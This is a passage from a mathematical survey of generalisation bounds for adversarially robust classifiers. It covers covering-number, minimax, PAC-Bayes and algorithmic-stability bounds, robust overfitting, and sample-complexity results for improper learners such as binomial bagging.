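The factor $m$ is roughly the square root of the number of weights in a layer. If every weight matrix has rank at most $k$, this factor falls to about $\sqrt{km}$. The bound depends on the attack radius only through $X_\varepsilon$. For a regularised version of the adversarial risk, *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) likewise bounds the covering number of an adversarial class by that of the ordinary class.

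*Bridging the Gap*, by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, brings Maurey's lemma back. Its bound on the robust generalisation gap for the ρ-margin loss, with activations of Lipschitz constant 1 and up to logarithms, is

$$\frac{X_\varepsilon}{\rho\sqrt n}\ \prod_{l=1}^Ls_l\ \Bigl(\sum_{l=1}^L\Bigl(\frac{a_l}{s_l}\Bigr)^{2/3}\Bigr)^{3/2},$$

where $a_l$ is a limit on the sum of the absolute weights in layer $l$. With $X_0$ in place of $X_\varepsilon$, this is the first version of the 2017 bound for ordinary networks. Once the norms are fixed, the width and the dimension enter only through a logarithm and through $X_\varepsilon$.

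The proof introduces a "uniform cover" of each weight matrix, a finite set of matrices meant to work for every perturbed input. As printed, the definition lets the approximating matrix depend on the input, but the perturbed input in the proof depends on the approximating matrices, so the argument is circular. We can avoid this by applying Maurey's lemma to the weight matrix itself instead of to its product with the inputs. The mean of $k$ single-entry matrices can approximate $W$ to within $a/\sqrt k$ in Frobenius norm, and hence $WX$ to within $ab/\sqrt k$ for every input matrix $X$ of norm at most $b$. The number of candidate matrices is the same, and we can choose the approximation before the adversary chooses the perturbation, so the theorem holds up to constants.

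The weights determine whether this bound improves on the 2022 bound. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 neurons. If it has one non-zero weight, $a_l/s_l$ is 1, far below the factor $m=100$ in the earlier bound. If it passes each input to one neuron unchanged, the ratio is 100, equal to $m$. If all the weights are $0.1$ or $-0.1$ with random signs, their absolute values add up to 1,000, the spectral norm is about 2, and the ratio is about 500. The newer bound also grows faster with depth. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller only when the absolute weights in a typical layer add up to less than about $m/L$ times the spectral norm. As with linear classifiers, an $\ell_1$ limit helps when the weights are sparse.

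*Bridging the Gap* also claims a strictly tighter bound than that of Mustafa and colleagues. The comparison relies on the sum of absolute weights being at most $\sqrt d$ times the group norm, while the grid adds a factor of at least $\sqrt{Ld}$. In a hidden layer, however, the first factor depends on the size of that layer, not on $d$, so the comparison is justified only if the hidden layers are not much wider than the input.

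### The minimax approach

Tu, Zhang and Tao avoid covering the attack set by guarding against the stronger adversary mentioned earlier, who may shift the data distribution by up to $\varepsilon$ in 1-Wasserstein distance. In *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018), they treat the problem as a minimax one, in which the learner minimises the worst risk over nearby distributions. Write $h(x)$ for the loss at $x$ with the label held fixed. By duality, the worst risk is

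$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Bigl\{\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb E\sup_{x'}\bigl[h(x')-\lambda\|x'-x\|\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the adversary's penalty per unit of movement. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest value at which moving a training input never raises the loss by more than the penalty. The supremum at each training input is then the ordinary loss, so the worst risk on the sample is at most the ordinary training loss plus $\lambda\varepsilon$. This $\lambda$ never exceeds $\mathrm{Lip}(\phi)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ and can be much lower, because it depends only on how fast the loss rises from the training inputs.

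To extend this to new data, we have to cover the functions inside the expectation, which depend on both the classifier and $\lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ by $\delta$ changes such a function by at most $\delta D$, where $D$ is the diameter of the input region. We therefore need only cover the ordinary losses over the whole region and place a grid on the interval $[0,\Lambda]$ of possible values of $\lambda$. The grid adds a complexity term of order $\Lambda D/\sqrt n$, which does not depend on the number of weights.

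The term $\lambda\varepsilon$ does not shrink as the sample grows. At the Lipschitz limit of 56 in the numerical case, it would be 5.6 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The training side contains the ordinary loss plus $\lambda\varepsilon$, not the loss under attack, so this is again a bound on the adversarial risk rather than on the robust generalisation gap.

### Comparison of the bounds

The table shows each bound's explicit dependence when the norm limits are fixed and all layers have similar norms. Fixing the norm limits hides the product of spectral norms, which grows exponentially with depth when the norms are above 1. "Input size" means that the bound depends on $\varepsilon$ through $X_\varepsilon$, which adds a term $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ under an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

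| Bound | Training loss in the bound | Attack radius ε | Dimension d | Depth L | Width m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, semidefinite surrogate | Surrogate | Linear | Logarithmic | One hidden layer | Logarithmic |
| Khim and Loh, tree transformation | Tree-transformed | Linear | None | $\sqrt L$ | None |
| Awasthi and colleagues, general case | Adversarial | Input size | $\sqrt d$ | One hidden layer | $\sqrt m$ |
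| Mustafa and colleagues, grid | Adversarial | $\sqrt{\log\varepsilon}$ and input size | $\sqrt d$ | At least $L^{3/2}$ | Logarithmic |
| Xiao and colleagues (2022), weight cover | Adversarial | Input size | Through $m\ge d$ | $\sqrt{L\log L}$ | $m$ |
| *Bridging the Gap*, sparse weight cover | Adversarial | Input size | Logarithmic | $L^{3/2}$ | Logarithmic |
| Tu, Zhang and Tao, minimax | Ordinary plus $\lambda\varepsilon$ | Linear, constant in $n$ | Through the cover of the class | Through the cover of the class | Through the cover of the class |

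## Bounds that depend on the trained weights and the training procedure

The covering bounds set limits on the weights in advance and hold for every network within them, including networks that training would never produce. PAC-Bayes and stability bounds use more information about the trained network. A PAC-Bayes bound depends on how much random noise the trained weights can tolerate, and a stability bound depends on how much the trained network changes if we replace one training example.

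### Random noise in the weights

PAC-Bayes theorems concern classifiers that draw their weights at random. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a distribution $P$ over weights, the prior. After training, it chooses a second distribution $Q$ and pays for the distance between the two, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, start from a theorem of this kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

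$$\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}R_\varepsilon(f_w)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\widehat R_\varepsilon(f_w)+2\sqrt{\frac{2\bigl(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2n/\delta)\bigr)}{n-1}},$$

where $\widehat R_\varepsilon$ is the error under attack on the training sample. The attack needs no special treatment here, because the theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1.

Let $P$ give every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\nu$, and let $Q$ be the same distribution centred on the trained weights $w$. The divergence is then $\|w\|^2/(2\nu^2)$, so doubling $\nu$ cuts it to a quarter. But too much noise in the weights raises the training error.

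To reach a statement about the trained network itself, suppose that with probability at least one half the noise changes the adversarial margin by less than $\rho/2$ at every possible input. Keep only the noise draws that do so. Wherever the trained network fails under attack, the adversarial margin of each remaining noisy network is below $\rho/2$. In the other direction, a training example on which a noisy network has an adversarial margin of at most $\rho/2$ has one below $\rho$ in the trained network. Applying the theorem to the event "adversarial margin at most $\rho/2$" gives

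$$R_\varepsilon(f_w)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\{m_\varepsilon(x_i,y_i)\le\rho\}+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

Discarding the other draws increases the divergence by a factor of at most about two, and the larger constants allow for this. The first term is the same count that gave an upper bound on the average ρ-margin loss under attack.

### From the noise to the adversarial margin

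It remains to find how much noise the adversarial margin can tolerate. Without an attack, let $U_l$ be the noise in layer $l$ of an $L$-layer ReLU network, with spectral norm at most $\|W_l\|/L$. The output at $x$ then changes by at most

$$e\,\|x\|\ \prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|\ \sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\|U_l\|}{\|W_l\|}.$$

Each layer passes on the errors of the layers before it and adds its own, and the factor $e$ covers the compounding.

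Under attack, the noise also changes the input that the adversary chooses. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) compared the outputs of the original and the noisy network, each at its own attacked input, for specific attacks such as a single gradient step. Those outputs can be far apart even when the weights are close. For example, take the score $f_w(x)=wx+x^3$ at $x=0$, with label $y=+1$ and attack radius $\varepsilon=1$. If $w=0.001$, a gradient attack moves the input to $-1$, and the margin is $-1.001$. If $w=-0.001$, it moves the input to $+1$, and the margin is $0.999$.

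An exact adversary moves the input to $-1$ in both cases, and the margins are $-1.001$ and $-0.999$. In general, the minima of two functions over the same ball differ by at most the largest difference between the functions on that ball. The covers of the weights rely on this inequality, and Xiao and colleagues apply it to the margins instead of the outputs. If clean inputs have Euclidean length at most $B$, attacked inputs have length at most $B+\varepsilon$, so the noise bound above holds for the adversarial margin with $B+\varepsilon$ in place of $\|x\|$ and an extra factor of 2 for more than two classes.

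They then choose the largest $\nu$ that keeps the change below $\rho/2$. A Gaussian noise matrix of width $m$ has a spectral norm of order $\nu\sqrt m$, up to a logarithm, which is how the width enters. With $C$ a constant, the result for Euclidean attacks is

$$R_\varepsilon(f_w)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\{m_\varepsilon(x_i,y_i)\le\rho\}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2m\ln(Lm)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(Ln/\delta)}{\rho^2n}},$$

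$$\Phi(w)=\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|^2\ \sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|^2}.$$

The prior cannot depend on the trained weights, so the proof uses a grid of values for $\nu$ fixed in advance, and choosing among them adds a logarithmic term to the bound. At $\varepsilon=0$ the bound is the one Neyshabur and colleagues proved in 2017 for ordinary training.

### How little the radius matters

Suppose again that the inputs have length at most 10. A Euclidean attack of radius 0.1 raises $B+\varepsilon$ from 10 to 10.1, so for fixed weights and a fixed ρ the main term of the bound grows by 1%. If the radius doubles, the term grows by 2%. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.1 on 784 pixels, the attacked inputs have length at most 12.8, and the term grows by 28%.

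The bound of Farnia and colleagues has an additional factor. For the gradient attack, it multiplies $\Phi$ by $(1+C_{\text{fgm}})^2$, where

$$C_{\text{fgm}}=\frac\varepsilon\kappa\ \prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|\ \sum_{l=1}^L\prod_{j=1}^l\|W_j\|$$

and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, at every point near the data. With five layers of spectral norm 2 and $\varepsilon=\kappa=0.1$, $C_{\text{fgm}}$ is $32\times62=1{,}984$. The attack then raises the bound about 2,000 times, compared with 1% in the newer bound. Xiao and colleagues print the factor without the square, but Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, print it with the square, which fits the proof because the divergence depends on $1/\nu^2$. They also list smooth activations among the assumptions, which excludes ReLU.

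The hinge loss does not satisfy the gradient condition because it is flat wherever the margin exceeds 1, so $\kappa=0$ and the bound is infinite. Like the bound of Gao and Wang, this one covers only a specific attack.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and measured gaps

Xiao, Sun and Luo evaluated the bounds on VGG-19, a deep image classifier. The table gives the measured gaps beside the bounds.

| Dataset | Gap, ordinary training | Bound | Gap, adversarial training | Bound |
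|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | $1.33\times10^4$ | 9.67% | $3.23\times10^4$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | $1.34\times10^9$ | 51.41% | $5.97\times10^{10}$ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | $3.41\times10^{11}$ | 78.82% | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

All six bounds are vacuous because they exceed 1, the largest possible gap in error rates. They rise with the measured gap across datasets and from ordinary to adversarial training, but not in proportion to it. On MNIST, adversarial training makes the gap nearly nine times larger and the bound 2.4 times larger. On CIFAR-10, it makes the gap less than six times larger and the bound 45 times larger. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and adversarial training on MNIST produce almost the same gap, but their bounds differ by a factor of 40,000.

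Very little of the increase on CIFAR-10 can come from $B+\varepsilon$. Shifting every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common attack radius, adds at most 1.7 to its Euclidean length, which can reach 55. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the larger $\Phi$ of adversarially trained weights is a likely cause of the larger gap. The numbers are consistent with this, but a bound that is ten orders of magnitude too large is weak evidence about causes. The proof shows, however, that the extra factors in the older bounds are unnecessary.

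The product of spectral norms enters the bound only in the step from the noisy networks to the trained one. A bound for a network whose weights are still drawn at random does not need this step. According to Xiao and colleagues, Mustafa and colleagues obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2023 for such networks under attack.

Two papers from 2026 change the noise instead. Jin and colleagues let the noise in different weights be correlated, and derive a penalty on these correlations to use during training. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, by Liang, Yi and colleagues, studies networks that classify graphs. Small changes to any one weight matrix can move the output of these networks in at most $K$ independent directions, where $K$ is the number of classes. The paper gives the noise a different size in the directions that affect the output,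 which replaces the width in the leading factor with $K$. The bound still contains norms of the trained weights.

### Replacing one training example

Stability analysis compares the models that the same training algorithm produces from two samples differing in a single example, rather than measuring what a class of networks can fit. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $u$ if, for every such pair of samples, the expected losses of the two models differ by at most $u$ at every test example. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) restates the theorem of Hardt, Recht and Singer that the expected robust generalisation gap is then at most $u$.

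Consider a second model, retrained after the $i$-th training example is replaced with a new one. By symmetry, its expected loss on the original $i$-th example equals the first model's expected loss on new data. The first model was trained on that example, and stability limits how much the two models' losses on it can differ. The resulting guarantee holds on average over training samples, whereas the earlier bounds hold with high probability.

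Stochastic gradient descent takes each step on one randomly chosen training example, so we can bound the distance between the two sets of weights step by step. Let $G$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the weights, $\gamma$ the step size and $T$ the number of steps. In most steps, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and smooth in the weights (smooth means that its gradient is Lipschitz) and $\gamma$ is small enough, such a step does not increase the distance. With probability $1/n$, the runs use different examples in a given step, and the distance grows by at most $2\gamma G$. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $2G\gamma T/n$, so the expected gap is at most $2G^2\gamma T/n$.

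### Corners in the worst-case loss

The argument fails under attack because the worst-case loss can have corners where the original loss has none. Take a single weight, the score $wx$, the smooth logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-ywx})$ and an input at 0. The adversary moves the input to $-\varepsilon$ or $+\varepsilon$, whichever makes the margin negative, and the worst-case loss is

$$\ln\bigl(1+e^{\varepsilon|w|}\bigr).$$

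Its slope jumps from $-\varepsilon/2$ to $\varepsilon/2$ at $w=0$, where the worst input switches sides.

Suppose two training runs have reached $w=0.01$ and $w=-0.01$, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a step size of 1, and both take a step on this example. The first moves to about $-0.04$ and the second to about $0.04$, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.08. A difference that began with one replaced example can therefore keep growing at steps where both runs use the same data.

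Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, bound this growth. Let $H_x$ be the Lipschitz constant, with respect to the input, of the loss's gradient in the weights. Two worst inputs for the same example lie at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so a switch between them changes the gradient by at most $2H_x\varepsilon$. Each step then adds up to $2\gamma H_x\varepsilon$ to the distance, and for a convex loss

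$$\text{expected gap}\ \le\ G\Bigl(2H_x\varepsilon+\frac{2G}{n}\Bigr)\gamma T.$$

The new term grows with the attack radius and the training time, and a larger sample does not reduce it. With $G=H_x=1$, $\gamma=0.01$ and $n=50{,}000$, the bound without an attack reaches 1 after 2.5 million steps, or 50 passes through the data. With an attack of radius $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound reaches 1 after about 500 steps, or 1% of one pass.

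*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) instead treats the worst-case loss as a general non-smooth loss, which gives a distance of order $G\gamma\sqrt T+G\gamma T/n$. Xiao and colleagues object that this bound does not depend on $\varepsilon$ and stays large even when the attack almost vanishes. The objection is fair for small radii, but the first term of the older bound grows only as $\sqrt T$. Both bounds apply to the same training run, so we can use whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants, the older one becomes smaller after $(G/2H_x\varepsilon)^2$ steps. With the same values of $G$ and $H_x$, that is 25 steps at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 2,500 at $\varepsilon=0.01$. The older bound is still too large to be useful in the numerical example, since $\gamma\sqrt T$ reaches 1 after 10,000 steps, a fifth of a pass through the data.

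Adding the optimisation error to the gap gives a bound on the adversarial excess risk over the best weights in the trained class. Longer training lowers the first and raises the second, and the sum is smallest at

$$T^*=\frac{D}{\gamma\sqrt{2GH_x\varepsilon+2G^2/n}},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. A larger attack radius calls for stopping earlier. Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound on the gap but leaves the bound on the optimisation error unchanged.

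Deep networks do not have convex losses. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) notes that if the original loss is smooth, the worst-case loss is still weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic makes it convex. Xiao and colleagues' bound for non-convex losses also has a term proportional to $\varepsilon T$, even though the step size shrinks like $1/t$.

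### The hinge loss already has a corner

Even without an attack, the hinge loss has a corner at margin 1. The gradient with respect to the weights jumps when an input crosses that margin, so no finite $H_x$ exists and the bound with the $\varepsilon T$ term does not apply. The general non-smooth bound applies with or without an attack, because the hinge loss of a linear score is convex in both cases.

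The attack then affects the bound only through $G$. For a linear score under a Euclidean attack, the gradient of the worst-case hinge loss has length at most $G=B+\varepsilon$. The bound on the gap is proportional to $G^2$, so with $B=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ the attack raises it by 2%. The $\ell_\infty$ attack of the same radius on 784 pixels raises $G$ from 10 to 12.8 and the bound by 64%. Adversarial training thus loses the benefit of smoothness for the logistic loss. The hinge loss lacks this benefit even without an attack, because it is not smooth.

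A penalty on the weights can restore stability even when the loss is not smooth. If training adds $\tfrac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ to the average hinge loss and finds the exact minimum, a classical argument bounds the effect of one example by a multiple of $G^2/(\lambda n)$, which goes to zero as the sample grows. The ρ-margin loss has no such guarantee because it is not convex.

### Robust overfitting

In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter found that after a certain point in adversarial training, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. This is called robust overfitting. Test accuracy rarely falls in this way in ordinary training of deep networks. They recommended early stopping, with a separate validation set to decide when.

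Xiao and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2022 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet. On the first three, they lowered the step size after 100 passes through the data, and test accuracy began to fall at about that point. With a constant step size and $\ell_\infty$ radii from 2/255 to 10/255, test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. The fall was closer to proportional to $T$ at the smallest radius and to $\sqrt T$ at large ones, and they do not explain the difference. The smaller of the two stability bounds has the same pattern, since it switches from $T$ to $\sqrt T$ earlier when $\varepsilon$ is large. This match is suggestive at best, because both bounds are upper bounds for convex losses and the networks' losses are not convex.

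The stability bound that contains $\varepsilon$ changes in the right direction with both the radius and the training time, but its values are vacuous under the constants above. It is also the same for easy and difficult images, because uniform stability takes the worst case over all pairs of samples, as *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* points out.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, showed that overfitting depends on the difficulty of the training images. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack during training, then trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 passes on the 10,000 easiest images, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 chosen at random. The attack was projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The network did not overfit on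 the easiest images, but it did on the random ones. On the hardest images, overfitting was more severe still and training failed. Some of these images were ambiguous or had the wrong label. Larger attack radii made the overfitting worse.

*Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2025) bounds the generalisation gap by the expansiveness of the attack, and attributes robust overfitting under projected gradient descent to the sign function in each step. The sign function discards the size of each gradient coordinate, so values of 0.001 and $-0.001$ produce full-length steps in opposite directions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Fast Gradient Sign Method also uses the sign function, and Liu and colleagues saw no severe overfitting when they trained with that attack, although the resulting networks were not truly robust.

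These experiments across attack radii date from 2021 and 2022 and use small image classifiers, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. The newer paper by Liang and colleagues is purely theoretical, so it contains no experiments that could update these results.

### Noisy labels and the law of robustness

The law of robustness also concerns noisy labels, such as those of mislabelled images. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that, for well-behaved input distributions, a function with a bounded Lipschitz constant needs on the order of $nd$ parameters to fit such labels, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the input dimension. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, $nd$ is about 47 million. They left open how the law relates to the robust generalisation gap.

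More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for squared loss under Euclidean attacks. Let $v$ be the average variance of the label given the input, which no function can predict, and let $\widehat R_0(f)$ be the training loss without an attack. They prove that

$$\text{robust gap}\ \ge\ v-\Bigl(\sqrt{\widehat R_0(f)}+\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\varepsilon\Bigr)^2.$$

On new data, the risk under attack is at least $v$. On the training sample, an attack changes each prediction by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\varepsilon$, so the training loss under attack is at most the squared term. This result is a lower bound, unlike the others in this section, so it shows that a gap must exist.

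Suppose that the labels are $+1$ or $-1$ and that noise flips 10% of them, so $v=0.36$. Suppose also that a function with Lipschitz constant 1 has a training loss of 0.04. The lower bound on the gap is then 0.32 without an attack, 0.27 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 0.11 at $\varepsilon=0.3$, and it is vacuous once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.4. The bound therefore falls as the radius grows, while the measured gap rises. The two are consistent, though the result explains why fitting noise causes a gap but not why stronger attacks widen it.

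A class must also be rich enough to produce a gap, so the lower bound on the gap implies a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Over the whole class, More and colleagues find that this constant must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$, the rate that Wu and colleagues had proved without an attack. For functions with a small adversarial loss, they obtain a bound that also depends on $\varepsilon$, and suggest that the attack affects the bound only when the class is restricted in this way. The proof doesn't support that interpretation, because the bound still depends on $\varepsilon$ when the size limit is at its maximum and the local class includes every function. The assumption also concerns the training loss without an attack, so the bound with $\varepsilon=0$ applies to the same function and requires a larger Lipschitz constant than the bound with $\varepsilon>0$.

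For images, the rate $n^{1/d}$ grows very slowly with $n$, reaching only 1.014 when $n=60{,}000$ and $d=784$. The result also assumes noisy labels and a training loss below the noise level. More and colleagues leave experiments and the extension to classification losses for later work.

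## Whether robust classification needs more data

The measured gaps suggest that a classifier needs more data to withstand attacks than to do well on clean inputs. The bounds so far cannot settle this, because nearly all are only upper bounds on the gap and depend on norms or on the training run. For ordinary classification, learning theory gives a sharper answer that depends on the class of classifiers only through its VC dimension.

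A class shatters a set of points if its members can produce every pattern of labels on them. The VC dimension $V$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Rules that predict $+1$ above a threshold on the real line have $V=1$. They can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two points $+1$ and the larger $-1$. Linear classifiers with a constant term have $V=d+1$. Rescaling a score changes no predictions, so $V$ does not depend on the size of the weights.

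Suppose a learner must find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier whose error is at most $\tau$ above that of the best classifier in the class. Without an attack, this takes on the order of $(V+\log(1/\delta))/\tau$ examples if some classifier in the class makes no errors (the realizable case), and $(V+\log(1/\delta))/\tau^2$ without that assumption (the agnostic case). Choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors matches these sample sizes to within a logarithmic factor.

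### A class that defeats every learner confined to it

This simple rule can fail completely under attack. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, construct a class with $V=1$ that no proper learner (one whose output must belong to the class) can robustly learn.

The example uses $3n$ inputs, all labelled $+1$, whose attack sets do not overlap. The class has one classifier for every choice of $n$ vulnerable inputs from these $3n$. Each classifier predicts $-1$ at a single point near each of its vulnerable inputs, within the attack radius, and $+1$ everywhere else. No two classifiers share a $-1$ point.

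This class cannot shatter two points. If one classifier predicts $-1$ at both points, all the others predict $+1$ at both, so the two mixed patterns never occur. Otherwise, the pattern with $-1$ at both points never occurs.

Suppose the data come from only $2n$ of the inputs, all equally likely. The classifier that is vulnerable at the other $n$ inputs has an adversarial risk of zero, but the learner is not told which inputs those are. With $n=100$, 200 of the 300 inputs can occur in the data, and the sample contains at most 100 of them. A proper learner can place its 100 vulnerable inputs among those it has not seen, but at least half of the unseen inputs can occur in the data. About 50 of the 200 inputs that can occur are then vulnerable, which gives an adversarial risk of 25%. Montasser and colleagues prove that the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combine such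 classes for all values of $n$ into one class, still with $V=1$, for which no sample size is enough for a proper learner.

The training loss makes no difference, because the result covers every rule that outputs a member of the class. Montasser (2026) points out in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that minimising a surrogate loss can fail in the same way.

A majority vote of any three different classifiers in the example solves the problem. No two of them predict $-1$ at the same point, so the vote predicts $+1$ everywhere and no attack succeeds. The vote is not in the class, but an improper learner may output a classifier outside the class. Montasser and colleagues prove that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every attack.

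Their learner needs a sample of order $VV^*/\tau$ in the realizable case, up to logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension $V^*$ swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers on which the inputs can produce every pattern of labels. It can be as large as $2^{V+1}-1$, or 2,047 for $V=10$, but for linear classifiers it is of the same order as $V$.

### Why the margin bounds still hold

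The robust margin bound also applies to this class, but it is vacuous. For any $n$ of the inputs and any subset of them, some classifier in the class is vulnerable on exactly that subset. If the scores are $+1$ and $-1$, the adversarial margins can therefore match every pattern of random signs, so their Rademacher complexity is 1. The ordinary margins at the same inputs are always $+1$ and have complexity 0.

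Limits on the norms prevent this. An attack lowers every margin of a linear classifier by the same amount, so the weights cannot be chosen to make arbitrary inputs vulnerable. For networks with limited norms, the covering bounds show that the complexity of the adversarial losses shrinks as the sample grows. If the Lipschitz constant is also limited, points near an isolated $-1$ point must have small margins, which the ρ-margin loss penalises.

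However, a margin bound compares the errors under attack with a margin loss, which may be large even for the most robust classifier in the class. The bound therefore does not guarantee that a proper learner gets close to the lowest adversarial classification risk in the class. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether any natural class of networks, possibly with bounded weights, needs an improper learner to get close to that risk.

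### Voting over random half-samples

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, a preprint from September, remove the factor $V^*$. Let $R_{\mathcal F}$ be the lowest adversarial classification risk in the class. They construct an improper learner whose output $\hat h$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat h)\ \le\ R_{\mathcal F}+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R_{\mathcal F}\,(V+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

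In the realizable case, where $R_{\mathcal F}=0$, a sample of order $(V+\log(1/\delta))/\tau$ is enough. In the agnostic case, the order is $(V+\log(1/\delta))/\tau^2$. These are the same orders as for learning without an attack, and no learner can improve on them for all attacks at once, because the attacks include one of radius zero. The radius affects the bound only through the benchmark $R_{\mathcal F}$, which rises with $\varepsilon$, so a larger radius makes the realizable case less likely.

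The method, binomial bagging, uses a robust empirical risk minimiser, which picks the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors under attack on the examples it receives. The learner keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and applies the minimiser to the examples it keeps. The exact version does this for all $2^n$ subsets of the sample and averages the predictions. In the realizable case, it then predicts the majority label. Each classifier may be vulnerable somewhere near a given input, but to change the majority the adversary must find a single point that fools at least half of them.

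### The counting proof

In the realizable case, some classifier in the class makes no errors under attack on the sample of $n$ examples. Let $q$ be the number of examples on which an attack succeeds against the vote trained on the other $n-1$. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that $q\le60V$, however large the sample.

For each of these $q$ examples, fix an attacked input $z_i$ that the vote without example $i$ gets wrong. For any subset $A$ of the full sample, let $h_A$ be the minimiser trained on $A$.

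Half of all subsets omit example $i$, and at least half of those give a classifier that is wrong at $z_i$, because the majority is wrong there. So at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong at each $z_i$, and the number of points where $h_A$ is wrong, averaged over all subsets $A$, is at least $q/4$. No classifier can be wrong at more than $q$ points, so at least 1/16 of the subsets must give classifiers that are wrong at $q/5$ points or more. Otherwise the average would be below $q/4$.

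By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension $V$ produces at most $(eq/V)^V$ label patterns on $q$ points when $q\ge V$. At least a fraction $1/\bigl(16(eq/V)^V\bigr)$ of all subsets must therefore yield classifiers with the same label pattern, and that pattern has at least $q/5$ errors.

But a subset that contains example $i$ cannot produce an error at $z_i$. Its minimiser makes no errors under attack on the examples it has kept, and $z_i$ is in the attack set of one of them. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets do so. Combining the two fractions gives

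$$2^{q/5}\ \le\ 16\left(\frac{eq}{V}\right)^V.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only polynomially, so $q$ cannot be large. For $V=1$ and $q=60$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,610, which is a contradiction.

The proof never uses the size or shape of the attack set, so the bound has no term in $\varepsilon$ or in a covering number of the attack ball. By symmetry, the expected adversarial risk of a vote trained on $n$ examples equals the expected value of $q/(n+1)$ for a sample of $n+1$ examples, so it is at most $60V/(n+1)$. To get a high-probability bound, Hanneke and Shaeiri train such votes on the first $t$ examples for many values of $t$ and combine the results by majority vote.

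The constant is still large. Linear classifiers on 784 pixels have $V=785$, so with 60,000 images the bound on the expected risk is 0.78, which is higher than the risk of random guessing.

In the agnostic case, a minimiser may misclassify even the kept examples. The learner then uses the average prediction as a score instead of rounding it at one half, and chooses the cut-off on a separate part of the sample. The proof compares each minimiser's errors on the kept examples with those of the best classifier for the whole sample. It then uses Rademacher complexity to bound how much worse the minimiser does on the omitted examples.

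### Concurrent work and the number of minimisers

Hanneke and Shaeiri credit Montasser with obtaining the realizable rate slightly earlier, in independent work. Montasser's learner also takes a vote over robust minimisers, but trains them on bootstrap samples, which draw examples with replacement. He reduces the agnostic case to the realizable one, which adds a factor of $\log n$ to the main term of the excess risk.

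Averaging over all $2^n$ subsets is impossible in practice, but averaging over a random selection of them is enough. Montasser's learner calls the minimiser on the order of $V^*+\log(1/\delta)$ times. He also proves that, for some classes, any learner that can access the class only through the minimiser needs at least $V^*$ calls. With fewer calls, its adversarial risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on some distribution, however many examples it has. For these classes $V^*=2^{V+1}-1$, so the exponential dependence on $V$ that the new bounds remove from the sample size remains in the number of calls.

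### A distribution on which robustness needs more data

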